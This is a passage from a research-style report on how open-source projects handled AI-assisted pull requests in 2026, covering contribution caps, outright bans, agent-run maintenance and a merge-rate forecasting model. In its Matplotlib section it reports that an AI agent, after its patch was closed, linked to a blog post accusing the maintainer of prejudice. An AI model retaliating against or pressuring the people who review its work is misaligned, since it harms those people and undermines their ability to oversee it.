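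Disclosure lines could help researchers count AI-assisted patches, but only if the lines stay in the patches. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed simplifying the kernel's disclosure line, arguing that naming the model gave companies free advertising. According to the discussion of that proposal, at least one maintainer removes the line before applying patches.

GitHub has added ways for projects to limit submissions, whether or not AI wrote them. By February 2026, a project could restrict pull requests to its collaborators or turn them off, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. In June, GitHub (2026) let projects cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, including any opened by that person's agent. By October, curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, allowed each contributor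 two open pull requests.

A cap on submissions can raise the merge rate even if models don't improve, because it pushes people to submit their best work. Suppose a cap reduced the 400 submissions in the opening example to 150, of which 100 were good. The merge rate would rise from 35% to 67%, but the project would accept 40 fewer patches.

Some projects refuse outside patches. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes Flue, a tool for building agents, which automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside patches, and the maintainers of both projects prefer to run their own agents.

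Vercel, a web hosting company, set up a team of agents for its AI SDK, a library for building AI applications. By late June 2026 the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. One agent reproduces a bug, another writes a fix and another reviews it, and a person decides whether to merge. Four weeks after the agents started, Vercel reported that they wrote 25% to 35% of the pull requests the project merged. Like Google's figure for AI-written code, this is not an acceptance rate. One of Vercel's engineers says the team has more trust in an agent whose instructions and past results it knows than in one that a stranger runs.

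| Project | Rule | A good patch from an outsider's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | No use of language models in contributions | Maintainers refuse it if they recognise it |
| Linux kernel | A person reviews, signs and discloses | Maintainers can consider it if a person takes responsibility |
| curl | Two open pull requests per contributor | Maintainers can consider it, but the person's other patches may have to wait |
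| Flue | No outside pull requests | It becomes an issue or a discussion |

### The patch that Matplotlib rejected

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a patch to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison recounts that the agent was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a possible small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent's account then linked to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

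In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the agent's pull request. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The maintainers had also set the issue aside for new programmers to learn from, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing the solution and measuring its effect than it would have taken to make the change.

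Neither reason was about the quality of the patch. But after more discussion, the maintainers decided the speed improvement was too fragile and dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the change from a person either.

GitHub records all this as one closed pull request. A researcher who read only the first explanation would class it as a refusal of permission, but after reading the later discussion would class it as a change of too little value. Even the second classification is weak evidence about the agent's programming, because the idea for the change came from Shambaugh's own issue.

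### Maintainers who report better contributions

The quality of security reports sent to curl improved sharply in 2026. The project stopped paying for them on 1 February because so many were junk. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the junk was no longer a problem, though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The developers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October every recent report involved AI to some extent.

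Stenberg, who leads curl, mainly credits better tools for the trend, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Ending the payments might also have driven away careless reporters, but people from 27 other projects told him that they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, but the answers make a cause specific to curl less likely.

Better reports still take time to handle. In November Anthropic scanned curl's code and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the maintainers confirmed 5 of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 91% of the findings were real problems. Thirteen days after the findings arrived, 11 of the reported bugs were still waiting for attention.

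Finding a bug is also easier than writing an acceptable patch for it. Several of the findings came with proposed fixes, and a few were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) reports a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests of uneven quality, some from people who did not seem to understand what their agents had written. In response, curl lowered its cap to two. The improvement in curl's security reports is therefore weak evidence that its maintainers would accept more patches.

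Simon Willison, who maintains LLM, a tool for using language models from the command line, has had a better experience with patches. He has a model pick out the most useful fixes from the submissions. A recent release included fixes from 12 people, almost all AI-assisted, and reviewing them was much less work than he expected. He treats each pull request as a bug report with an example attached, merging some and writing a different fix for others. The pull requests he replaces with his own fix are still useful, but they would count as failures in a merge rate.

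This kind of sorting can make up for limited review time. In the opening example, maintainers who read a random 200 of the 400 submissions merged 70. If a model chose 200 that included 120 of the 140 good ones, they would merge 120 in the same time.

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that 80% of its pull requests involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), de Icaza writes that early AI fixes were wrong or superficial, but that over the previous year they had mostly come close to what was needed. De Icaza has models from two companies review each patch, then reads it line by line, and sometimes finishes an important fix after its author has disappeared, so a fix that comes close may still need work before it can be merged.

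De Icaza also argues that rules restricting AI use punish honesty and keep good fixes in private copies of the software. The game engine Godot rejected one of his small bug fixes, already tested in production, because he had disclosed using AI. Godot had banned autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code in July to protect its volunteer reviewers, according to Hackaday's *Godot’s New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026). Only 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied disclosed AI use at the outset, so some people may already stay quiet about it, whether because of the rules or for other reasons.

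Willison and de Icaza know their projects thoroughly, like AI tools and have access to the best models. Large projects with many volunteers may not be able to copy them. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 77% of maintainers used AI tools themselves, but most of those on large projects said reviews had become longer.

### What a forecaster could have foreseen in 2024

Even before language models, acceptance depended partly on a contributor's reputation and past dealings with the project, and growing numbers of pull requests strained reviewers, according to earlier research cited by Raskin and colleagues. In 2021, GitHub let maintainers limit who could approve or request changes to a pull request because outsiders were posting spam reviews (GitHub, 2021).

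A forecaster could have added that models would make patches much easier to write, but that a person would still have to read them. If people submitted more patches as a result, reviewers would have less time for each one, and some projects would restrict contributions from outsiders.

The timing and scale were much harder to predict. Maintainers had flagged only a handful of pull requests as slop by December 2024. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy, of which projects created 8 in 2025 and 84 in 2026. A forecaster could not have predicted from the 2024 record that curl's security reports would go from mostly junk to mostly useful within a few months.

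### Adding permission and review time to a forecast

A forecaster can separate the three influences on whether a submission gets merged:

actual merge rate = w·v·m

The acceptance rate is w × v × m, where w is the share of submissions that the projects' rules permit, v is the share of permitted submissions that somebody reviews before the deadline, and m is the share of reviewed submissions that maintainers find good enough. The number of merges is this rate times the number of submissions, so merges can rise while the rate falls.

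The running forecast concerns only m, because it predicts what a maintainer *would* merge. METR's blind, paid reviews come close to measuring m alone. The forecast of 44% and the estimated result of about 30% therefore need no correction for project rules or crowded review queues.

A forecast of actual merges needs to account for project rules and review capacity. If m is 30%, 10% of submissions go to projects that ban AI (so w is 90%), and reviewers reach 70% of the rest, the actual merge rate is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 19%. The 70% is only an illustration, because none of these surveys or studies measured it. The value of w would be much lower if projects strictly enforced their requirements for human involvement and nobody had checked the agent's work.

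For patches submitted by the end of 2025, w was probably still high, since most of the dedicated policies came later. For 2027, the forecaster would have to estimate w and v separately and specify who runs the agent. At Flue, for example, w is zero for an agent run by a stranger, however good its patches are, but not for one run by the maintainers.
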